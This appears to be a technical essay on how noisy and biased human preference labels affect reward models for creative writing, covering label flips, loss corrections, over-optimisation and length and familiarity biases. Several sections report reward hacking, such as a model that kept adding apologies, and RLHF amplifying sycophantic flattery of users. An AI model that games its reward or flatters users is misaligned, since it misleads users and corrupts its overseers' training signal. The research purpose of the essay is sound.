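A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on two days, but a formula always gives the same rating. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.77 with those from the matching formula, which used that psychologist's own weights. Multiplying the formula's accuracy of 0.31 by 0.77 gives 0.24, the accuracy left after the psychologist's departures from those weights. Some departures were useful because the psychologists also noticed patterns that a weighted sum can't express, which added about 0.05. The total of about 0.29 is close to the typical psychologist's actual accuracy of 0.28.

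Fitting a formula to experts' judgments helps when it removes more noise than insight. Averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists had already removed most of the noise, so fitting a formula to the average removed some insight and made the result slightly worse.

In the table, removing the noise raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.31, while fitting the weights to the diagnoses raised it to 0.46. The psychologists gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and a formula fitted to their ratings does the same.

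Later reviews mostly confirm the advantage, but its size varies a lot. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that formulas beat the judges overall, with no clear difference between experts and novices. In most tasks the gain in correlation was below 0.1, and in some the judges did better. For example, ten clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their formulas by about 0.15.

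Formulas had a smaller advantage when the standard of accuracy was somebody's opinion, as it always is in matters of taste. In one such task, formulas fitted to 13 physicians predicted another physician's verdicts better than the physicians did, by 0.08. In another, where an expert on treatment guidelines set the standard, formulas fitted to 40 general practitioners did worse than the practitioners, by 0.05.

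A reward model is a far more flexible formula, so it should capture more of the judges' insight. That flexibility also lets it fit noise if it has too few labels, but with enough labels it may well predict readers' general preferences better than a single reader does.

### What a split vote reveals

So far, we have treated every error as a slip that is equally likely on any pair. Readers make slips, such as clicking the wrong button, but they are mostly inconsistent on pairs that are close in quality. This inconsistency is useful to a Bradley–Terry model, which infers the size of a difference in quality from how often readers disagree.

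If readers always chose the better of two poems, a slightly better poem and a vastly better one would both win every time. The developer could learn the order of the poems directly from such choices, but not how much better one was than another. When readers' choices vary as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the developer can also learn the size of these differences from the win rates.

Slips interfere with this. If readers would choose a poem with probability p but slip at rate e, the poem wins with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. With a slip rate of 10%, an uncorrected Bradley–Terry model would infer the following about separate pairs.

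| True gap | Win rate without slips | Win rate with slips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 2.2 |

Large gaps shrink much more than small ones. No gap can look larger than about 2.2, because even a poem that should always lose wins a tenth of its comparisons through random errors.

Slips don't change the order of the poems if the developer compares randomly chosen pairs. A poem that would win 70% of its comparisons wins 66% with slips, and every other poem's average moves towards 50% in the same proportion. A Bradley–Terry model ranks items by these averages, so the ranking stays the same. But the gaps between scores shrink, which matters in reinforcement learning, where a higher score is traded off against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With compressed scores, the reward for avoiding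 a botched poem is too small compared with the reward for making a good poem slightly better.

### Training with a third of the labels wrong

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how reward models learn from labels with random errors. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, so that they knew the "true" score of every response. From 1,000 prompts they made 300,000 pairs of responses and labelled each pair twice, first by picking the response with the higher score, and then by drawing the winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The random draw changed 33.6% of the labels.

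They then trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. From as many as 8,192 responses to a new prompt, each small model selected the one it scored highest, and the researchers looked up the large model's score for that response. Without noise, the best improvement each small model achieved grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of labels. The trend persisted with the noisy labels, but the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest model, the curve explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% without noise.

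A good fit shows that the models kept learning at the expected pace, not that the noise cost nothing. But growth in line with √log M is so slow that losing labels is surprisingly cheap. If the errors had been uniform flips, 300,000 noisy labels would have been worth about 32,000 clean ones. With improvement exactly proportional to √log M, this loss would reduce it by only about 9%. (The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.)

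The study shows what happens when one judge with a fixed scale judges close pairs inconsistently. Human readers also differ from each other and share biases, which the experiment did not test.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved a guarantee for DPO and related methods when every label is equally likely to be flipped. The proof uses a simplified setting with two kinds of prompt, each with its own correct response. If the two kinds are far enough apart in the model's internal representation, the trained model's error rate stays close to zero at any flip rate e below a limit, which approaches 50% as the number of labels grows. If they are close together, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)².

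Their experiments with language models are consistent with this. They trained Llama models to respond to statements about a particular trait and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for a trait where the two kinds of statement were well separated than for one where they were not. Separation also depended on the model. A version of Llama already trained to follow instructions had the largest separation and tolerated flipped labels best, while the smallest model had the least separation and tolerated them worst.

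If this carries over to fiction, wrong labels should do little harm when a model learns to avoid botched stories, and more when it learns to tell good stories from excellent ones. They should also do less harm to a model that already represents the difference well. But the guarantee applies only to short training runs, because a large model that sees the same labels many times can memorise the wrong ones.

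### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows the flip rate, they can adjust the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss for each label with

[(1 − e) × loss for the recorded winner − e × loss for the recorded loser] / (1 − 2e)

The "loss for the recorded loser" is the loss if the label had named the other response as the winner. In the first example of a Bradley–Terry fit, the loss was 0.31 for a win by poem a and 1.31 for a win by poem b. With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If a is the true winner, nine labels in ten get the first value and one gets the second, so the average is 0.31, the same as the original loss for a correct label. The method still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on clean data.

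Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the judge and flipped 40% of the labels. The reviews scored 0.99 on average with the corrected loss and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Label smoothing, a common alternative that treats each recorded winner as only probably the winner, scored 0.83, which is worse than no correction.

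The researchers had flipped those labels themselves, so they knew the error rate. They didn't know the rate for a set of real conversations, so they tried several values, and 10% worked best. On that dataset, the corrected loss improved GPT-2's win rate by 24%, compared with 22% for ordinary DPO.

Estimating the flip rate from how often readers agree overstates it, because wavering gets counted as error. Suppose readers make no slips and split 73 to 27 on a pair of poems, but the developer has inferred a flip rate of 18% from 70% agreement across all pairs. The corrected loss treats the split as 86 to 14, so the gap between the poems' scores grows from 1 to about 1.85. For a pair that splits 90 to 10, the corrected win rate is above 100%, and training pushes the two scores apart without limit. The developer should correct only for slips, which they could estimate by including some pairs with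 an obviously bad poem.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a loss that doesn't require a known error rate. It limits the penalty for contradicting a label, however confident the reward model is, so a few wrong labels can't dominate training. They prove that flipped labels don't change which reward model is best, even if the flip rate varies between pairs, as long as it stays below one half. But the proof covers the extreme case in which the loss only counts correctly ordered pairs, and the model can then no longer learn from a split vote how far apart two items are. They tested the loss on simulated control tasks and a driving game, not on language.

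### Asking how much better

Developers can also get more information from each label by asking whether a response is slightly or much better. They have often chosen by hand how much each answer should count, for example by requiring a score gap of 3 points for "significantly better" and 1 point for "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn the boundaries between the answers from the data.

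Suppose the boundary between "about the same" and "slightly better" is at a gap of 0.5, the boundary for "much better" is at 2, and the negative boundaries mirror these. If poem a is ahead by 1 point, the model predicts the following answers about a.

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much better | 27% |
| Slightly better | 35% |
| About the same | 20% |
| Slightly worse | 13% |
| Much worse | 5% |

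A single rating of "slightly worse" is fairly weak evidence against *a*, while "much worse" is stronger. A win-or-loss label would record both ratings as losses.

The learned models came within one level of the reader's answer about 85% of the time, but this is an easy test to pass when there are only a few levels. The method also assumes that all readers put the boundaries between levels in the same places, although people often use scales differently. Fitting separate boundaries for each reader would fix this, but it requires enough labels from each reader to estimate them.

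### Throwing labels out

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and remove or reverse them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 such methods on four datasets. The most successful one checks each pair's label against six publicly available reward models and removes the pair if more than half of them disagree with the label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the finished language model's responses.

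| Dataset | No cleaning | Contradicted pairs removed | Contradicted labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing labels is riskier than removing them because the six models are sometimes wrong. If 60% of the contradicted labels are errors, reversing them all still leaves 40% wrong. Each of these labels is worth only about a twenty-fifth of a clean one, so removing them instead loses almost nothing. Cleaning can also do harm. On UltraFeedback, 10 of the 13 cleaning methods led to a lower score than no cleaning.

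The results probably overstate the winning method's advantage. It uses reward models to choose the data and another reward model to judge the outcome, so part of the gain may come from preferences that reward models share. In matters of taste, a committee of reward models that has learned the majority's preferences will also mark many of the minority's honest choices as errors.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for labels that contradict those of similar items and leaves out a fixed share of the worst cases, without using an outside committee. This allows the error rate to vary between items, but it assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. The assumption can fail in fiction, because a different last sentence can make one story much better than another with the same plot and nearly the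 same words.

Developers also can't easily tell how many labels to leave out. Pan and colleagues used a program to flag doubtful labels, and it flagged 39% of those in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations. Im and Li cite an earlier estimate of 25% to 30%. In another dataset, SHP, the program flagged 48%, which would make the labels almost worthless if all of these were flips. But Pan and colleagues score each response on its own, so a mediocre response that beat a worse one may look mislabelled.

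### More pairs or more labels per pair

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could collect one label for each of 3,000 pairs, or three for each of 1,000. With a flip rate of 18%, the majority of three labels is wrong about 9% of the time. A majority is worth 0.68 of a clean label, and a single label is worth 0.40. The 1,000 majorities are therefore worth about 680 clean labels and the 3,000 single labels about 1,200, so it is better to label new pairs than to collect more labels for the same ones.

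Random errors average out when many comparisons involve the same response or the same feature. In a proof by Aouad and colleagues, each response in a group is compared once with every other. In a group of 101 responses, each takes part in 100 noisy comparisons, and chance moves its share of wins by only about 5 percentage points. Similarly, a reward model can learn that readers like rhyme from hundreds of different poems, even without a reliable verdict on any one of them.

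If obtaining a new pair costs more than about 1.9 times as much as labelling it once, however, three labels per pair are the better choice. Poems written by a language model cost almost nothing, but a developer who commissions stories from professional writers should ask several readers about each pair.

Settling close pairs one at a time is impractical because it takes too many labels. If readers split 73 to 27, about ten labels are enough for the majority vote to be right 95% of the time, but if they split 55 to 45, it takes about 270.

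Buying only clear-cut pairs would leave out the close pairs that a model needs to get from good to excellent. Clear margins do help, though. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a reward model improves faster at picking the best response when that response usually wins by a clear margin, because a rough estimate of the scores is then good enough.

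Some repeated labels are worth buying even when new pairs are cheap, because they show how high the noise ceiling is.

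## Learning from labels that err in the same direction

If every reader makes the same error every time, labeling the same pairs again won't reveal it, and collecting more labels won't reduce it. Suppose readers' choices between stories follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each story's score equal to its quality plus 0.5 times an irrelevant feature, such as length, both measured in standard deviations. A reward model's estimate of the weight on length will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.18 after 100 random pairs and by about 0.02 after 10,000. More labels therefore bring the estimate closer to the readers' weight of 0.5, although the correct weight is 0.

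Testing the reward model on more labels from the same readers makes the problem worse, because a model that ignored length would match fewer of their choices than one that shared their length bias. The developer would probably reject the better model.

### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Now suppose the developer generates 16 drafts of a story and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality and length are independent and normally distributed, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 1.97.

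Gao, who made the standard measurements of this problem with two colleagues, gives a formula that divides such a gain among its components in proportion to their variances. Quality has a variance of 1 and the length term 0.25, so quality gets 80% of the 1.97 gain, or about 1.58. The length term gets the other 0.39. Because that term is half the length, the winner is about 0.79 standard deviations longer than average.

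Picking by quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77, so the bias reduces the gain only slightly here. The change in length is more noticeable. If drafts average 500 words with a standard deviation of 100, the winners average 579 words. With 1,000 drafts to choose from, the winners average 645 words, even though the readers' preference for longer drafts is no stronger.

Random noise of the same size would reduce quality just as much, but the winning drafts would not share an irrelevant feature. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a bias that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, so the error matters only if it favours some drafts over others.

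Reinforcement learning can enlarge a bias, as picking drafts can. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model trained with it kept adding apologies to its responses until training collapsed.

### When quality starts to fall

In the example, quality keeps rising with the number of drafts because extra length doesn't make a story worse. Suppose instead that a story's quality is its craft minus the square of its length, still measured in standard deviations from the average. Readers reward craft plus 0.5 times length and overlook the harm from length. The table shows the average gains over an unselected draft.

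| Drafts to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 2.51 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | −0.19 |

At first, the winning draft is only a little longer, and its better craft outweighs the small harm from the extra length. But when the winner is chosen from a million drafts, it is worse than a draft picked at random.

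This rise and fall is called reward over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many drafts, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started) and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Results improved when the trained reward models were larger or had more labels to learn from.

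The labels in that experiment always went to the response that the large model scored higher, so the fall came from what the small models had failed to learn. More labels can reduce that kind of error. A bias shared by human readers would instead have been built into the large model's scores and counted as quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it in training against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72%.

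Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows with √log M for M labels, but it also depends on K, the divergence allowed. The gain grows roughly with √K until K reaches about log M, and then stops growing. With a hundred times as many labels, a developer can allow only about 4.6 more units of divergence (the natural logarithm of 100) before reaching that limit. Collecting new labels on the trained model's own output also helps, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round gains less than the one before.

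### Errors with heavy tails

Quality can also stop rising when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If quality has no such tail and is independent of the errors, an extremely high score is most likely the result of an extremely large error. Raising the cutoff score for keeping drafts then eventually brings their average quality back to where it started. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, average quality keeps rising with the cutoff.

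A penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent this. A model could behave normally 9,999 times in 10,000 and once write something that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. Its average score would rise by about 100, but its behaviour would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors make such a strategy possible, though training might not find it.

They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found mostly light ones. When they searched for texts with extreme scores to use for this trick, they found that producing even the best one 1% of the time would take more than 13 units of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

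Kwa and colleagues suspect that quality fell in Gao's experiment because errors and quality aren't independent, as in the table above, where extra words raise the error and lower the quality. Even errors that average zero can distort selection if their size depends on quality. Suppose readers score very good and very bad poems exactly but are erratic about mediocre ones. With strong enough selection, the chosen poems will all be mediocre ones that readers happened to overrate.

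### A preference for the familiar

The bias most clearly connected to creative writing is a preference for familiar text, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and measured how probable each answer's wording was under two language models without preference training. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The fitted weight on familiarity was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

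Some of this preference may be reasonable, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often predictable. The answers also weren't stories or poems, where readers might value surprise more.

Even a weak preference for the familiar can reduce variety when many responses are equally good. In the standard theory of RLHF, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

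π_ref^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where π_ref is the starting model's probability for a response, α the weight on familiarity, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting. If responses tie on quality, only the first factor distinguishes them. Say the starting model writes a heist story 50% of the time, a ghost story 30% and a prose poem 20%, and all are equally good. With γ at 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the preference is in the labels. (The measured 0.57 can't go straight into the formula, which needs the probability of a whole response. Zhang and colleagues measured it per token, meaning per word or part of a word.)

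Lost variety may have causes other than preference labels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring kind of story, involving a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. It also cites work by Liu in which imitating example answers preserved variety but DPO, which trains on preference labels, reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the data, a model's output can be more varied than the text it should resemble.

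### The writer changes more than the judge

Models' writing may become less varied because readers prefer familiar text, the reward model learns their preference, and the language model learns to write that way. If developers then use the language model as a judge, it may reward familiar writing again.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training changes a model's writing and its judging together. They used two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Every version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To measure predictability, they recorded how surprising each token was to an untrained model from the other family.

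| Training stage | OLMo-2 stories | Zephyr stories |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 9.2% less surprising | 24.9% less surprising |
| After DPO | 7.0% less surprising | 24.0% less surprising |

The percentages compare the stories with stories from the same family before either stage. When the researchers asked the trained judges which of two stories was better, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so the true growth could be larger, up to about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

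In these two families, most of the fall in surprise came before DPO, so preference labels can't explain it. Imitation is the more likely cause. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own fully trained model. Preference training seems to have pushed each family further into its own style without making the stories more predictable to a model outside the family.

The results don't rule out typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the models' verdicts, not the human labels used to train them, and each story can be predictable without all the stories being alike. A small preference in a judge could also have a large effect after optimisation, just as a weight of 0.5 added 145 words to the best of 1,000 drafts. But the study does show that a developer can't infer from a model's predictable stories that it will mark down original ones.

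### Length and layout

Training changed the judges' response to length more than their response to predictability. Each figure below is the change in a story's chance of being picked when it is twice as long as its rival, calculated from the researchers' fitted slopes.

| Judge and question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, which is better | +5 points | +12 points |
| OLMo-2, which is better | −5 points | −11 points |
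| Zephyr, which is more creative | +8 points | +14 points |
| OLMo-2, which is more creative | 0 points | +7 points |

Not every judge prefers long stories, and a single word in the question can change whether a judge does. The study cut stories off at 220 tokens, so many of the longest were probably unfinished, which may be why OLMo-2's judge gave them lower scores.

After training to imitate example answers, Zephyr's judge rated a story with its words shuffled as more creative than the original 87% of the time. The other trained judges also failed this test, mostly by favouring whichever text came first. All of them passed when asked which text was better instead of which was more creative.

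Reward models have similar biases. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used small reward models as cheap substitutes for human labellers. The best model matched people's choices on 82% of pairs and differed from them mainly on style, such as wordiness and formatting.

### Flattery

A chatbot may praise a poem instead of giving an honest opinion when the user says how proud they are of it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes such flattery more common. It happens when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring possible answers. Under weak optimisation, it is enough for agreeing answers to score higher on average than critical ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough, even if most score badly.

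The starting model also has to flatter sometimes for training to make it flatter more. Suppose every flattering answer scores one point more than every honest one, and the optimisation strength is 1. A model that flatters half the time would end up flattering 73% of the time, one that flatters a tenth of the time would reach 23%, and one that never flatters wouldn't change.

The scores come to favour flattery only through pairs in which one answer flatters and the other doesn't. The margin by which flattery wins or loses in each kind of pair matters, as well as the number of kinds in which it usually wins. If flattery wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair but only 1% of the time in a tenth kind, the average log-odds is slightly negative, so training would reduce flattery at first.

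To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

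I expect flattery to be harder to remove from opinions of a poem than from those checkable answers, because nobody can show the labeller that the praise was wrong. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request labels the answers, in which case poets should not rate feedback on their own poems.

### Removing a bias that the developer knows about

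Developers can show readers pairs of stories of equal length, so that a preference for long stories can't affect the verdict. But a reward model trained only on such pairs gets no information about length, and could give a very long story almost any score. Developers could instead include pairs of unequal length and arrange for the longer story to win half of them. This also removes from the training data any preference for longer stories that readers had good reason to hold.

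Some features are hard to balance. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that were similar in length and quality and differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't produce less predictable text. Making its choice of words more random did, but one of the four stories they checked contradicted itself about whether a river existed. Picking the least predictable of the model's ordinary stories also selected incoherent ones. Across both methods, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, so a judge with the same preference might just be recognising coherence.

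Penalising length is more direct. In the best-of-16 example, subtracting 0.5 times length from the score would restore the full gain in quality of 1.77. Subtracting 1.0 times length would be no better than doing nothing, because the score would favour short stories as strongly as it had favoured long ones. The 2024 study of DPO found that a correction for length didn't fix over-optimisation and might make it worse.

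Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops flattery from increasing. The penalty needs a detector that recognises when the model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and training will exploit the detector's mistakes. A model might learn to flatter by omission, for example by discussing only the best line of a poem.

Keeping a model close to the starting model limits the effect of a bias even if the developer doesn't know what the bias is, but it also limits improvement. Picking from four drafts instead of 16 lowers the gains in length and quality by the same proportion, from 0.79 to 0.46 for length and from 1.58 to 0.92 for quality. In Gao's experiment, a penalty for diverging from the starting model worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from that model.

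### Asking for variety

To recover variety without retraining, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five responses along with their probabilities. They report that this makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. Human raters scored pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

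Asking for five jokes without probabilities already reached 2.93, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found something similar for questions with many valid answers. Asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones with a plain request for a list and 87% when the request also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with probabilities.

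Developers can also train for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that gives a model explicit markers for different modes of response, so that it doesn't settle on one. Any reward for variety still needs to be combined with a reliable measure of quality, because otherwise a model could earn it by writing a story with the words in random order.

### Correcting cheap labels with careful ones

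A developer who can afford only a few careful judgments can use them to correct many cheap ones. Say a cheap judge gives 10,000 stories an average score of 7.0. Careful readers give 100 similar stories an average of 6.4, and the cheap judge gives the same stories an average of 7.2. The cheap judge appears to score 0.8 too high, so the corrected average for the 10,000 stories is 6.2. The same idea works in training, where the developer corrects the labels' effect on the model instead of an average score.

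The correction is only as precise as the careful judgments allow. If the two sets of scores differ by amounts that vary with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.1, and a million more cheap scores wouldn't reduce it. Frankel and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction when the bias seems small. With unlimited cheap labels, the best share is

B² / (B² + S/n)

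where B is the size of the cheap labels' bias, n the number of careful judgments, and S the variation in them that the cheap labels can't predict. With S at 1 and n at 100, the developer should apply 98% of the correction for a bias of 0.8, but only 20% for a bias of 0.05.

They tested this by training a reward model with human labels for 5% of the pairs and cheap labels from another model for the rest. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on other human-labelled pairs.

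| Cheap labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction was worse than using the human labels alone once the cheap labeller's agreement with people fell to 66%. Partial correction did best in every row, but its result in the last row is suspicious. The labeller there agreed with people no more often than a coin toss would, so its labels should have added almost nothing, yet accuracy rose by five points. Some of the method's advantage must come from something other than information in the cheap labels.

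The method also treats the careful judgments as correct. If the careful readers like long stories as much as everyone else does, the correction leaves that bias in place. Hiring more careful readers would give a more precise estimate of what they prefer, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

Changing the conditions in which judges read may be more useful, as experimenters did with the colour, price and order of what they served. A careful reader who sees only two poems that day won't favour the one about a tractor just because it follows forty about autumn. Labels from a few hundred such readers could show how much the other labels need correcting. But for a bias that people have in every setting, such as a lifelong preference for familiar plots, there may be no unbiased readers.

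## What training has achieved in writing, images and music

Fein and colleagues trained reward models on Reddit stories, and the best ones picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of 2,480 new pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf language model they tested as a judge, did so in 73%, and small open models in 56–60%. Whether 78% is good depends on what the votes measure and how often another group of readers would vote the same way.

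### Cleaning up Reddit's votes

Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner's lead had to be at least a quarter of the winner's votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

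This cleaning mattered more than the number of labels. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at about 65% on the cleaned test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without balanced lengths, levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story. The 43,827 clean pairs produced a better model than either. (The comparison favours them somewhat, because the test pairs went through the same cleaning.)

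Even the clean labels depend a lot on chance. The smallest lead the rules allow is 14 votes to 10. With 24 votes cast at random between two equally popular stories, the split would be at least that uneven about 54% of the time.

Reddit doesn't hold each vote twice, so nobody can measure the noise ceiling directly, but it is probably above 78%. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write down criteria for each prompt before choosing a story, and it reached 80.7%. (Their table describes this as agreement with commercial AI judges. But its figures for other models are identical to those that Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes, so the description is probably a mistake.)

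A model that predicts Reddit votes may still be poor at choosing between AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that their reward model ranked best and worst. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair, and they chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. That is a small margin, given that the pairs came from opposite ends of such a large set. Stories by one language model may be too alike for readers to have strong preferences, but the crowd workers' tastes may also have differed from those of Reddit's voters.

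### Pairs without obvious mistakes

Reward models can do well on many tests by spotting errors. To test them on writing without obvious errors, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench for their paper *Beyond Correctness*. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models. They first removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the remaining texts from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative).

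| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasons first) | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasons first) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasons first) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (score only) | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (score only) | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B (score only) | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B (score only) | 46.8% | 53.5% |

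The four models that give only a score, as the reward models in RLHF usually do, averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but one of the four, RM-Mistral, scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far more than luck would explain. Another, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure with poems is unsurprising. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

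The models that write out an assessment before choosing averaged about 65%. The often-quoted 81.8% is the best of them on English alone.

Ying and colleagues also report that scores vary widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, one model scored 18% and another 82%. But nearly all the reward models' scores on Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, of which these two models got 2 and 9 right. Chance could explain much of the difference between them.

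### What filtering does to the ceiling

Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first rule can exclude pairs only because annotators can give both texts the same score. If they always had to choose, at least two of the three would agree on every pair.

Suppose each annotator scores the better text higher 50% of the time, the worse one higher 20% of the time, and both equally 30% of the time. A single annotator who has a preference is right 71% of the time. The two-out-of-three rule keeps about 60% of pairs, and 83% of their labels are right. The filter therefore raises the noise ceiling from 71% to 83% without making the annotators more reliable.

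The first rule also lets through some pairs that have no right answer. If annotators are equally likely to prefer either text and call a tie 30% of the time, the pair passes 56% of the time, with a random label. The second rule removes some of these pairs. To measure the ceiling that remains, someone would have to give the finished pairs to new annotators. The 81.8% suggests that the ceiling is at least about 82% for English.

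A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model can predict choices that several people agree on. It is weaker evidence of how well the model judges close pairs, because the filter removes many of them. The typical English winner scored 3 and the typical English loser 2, while the typical Chinese loser scored only 1.

Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the English winners vary about three times as much in length as the losers. A judge with no taste might therefore do well by picking the longer text whenever one is unusually long.

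### Does it help to reason first?

Fein and colleagues found that training a model to write an explanation before choosing the better story made it less accurate. That model reached only 72% accuracy, while one trained to choose directly was about as accurate as their best reward model.

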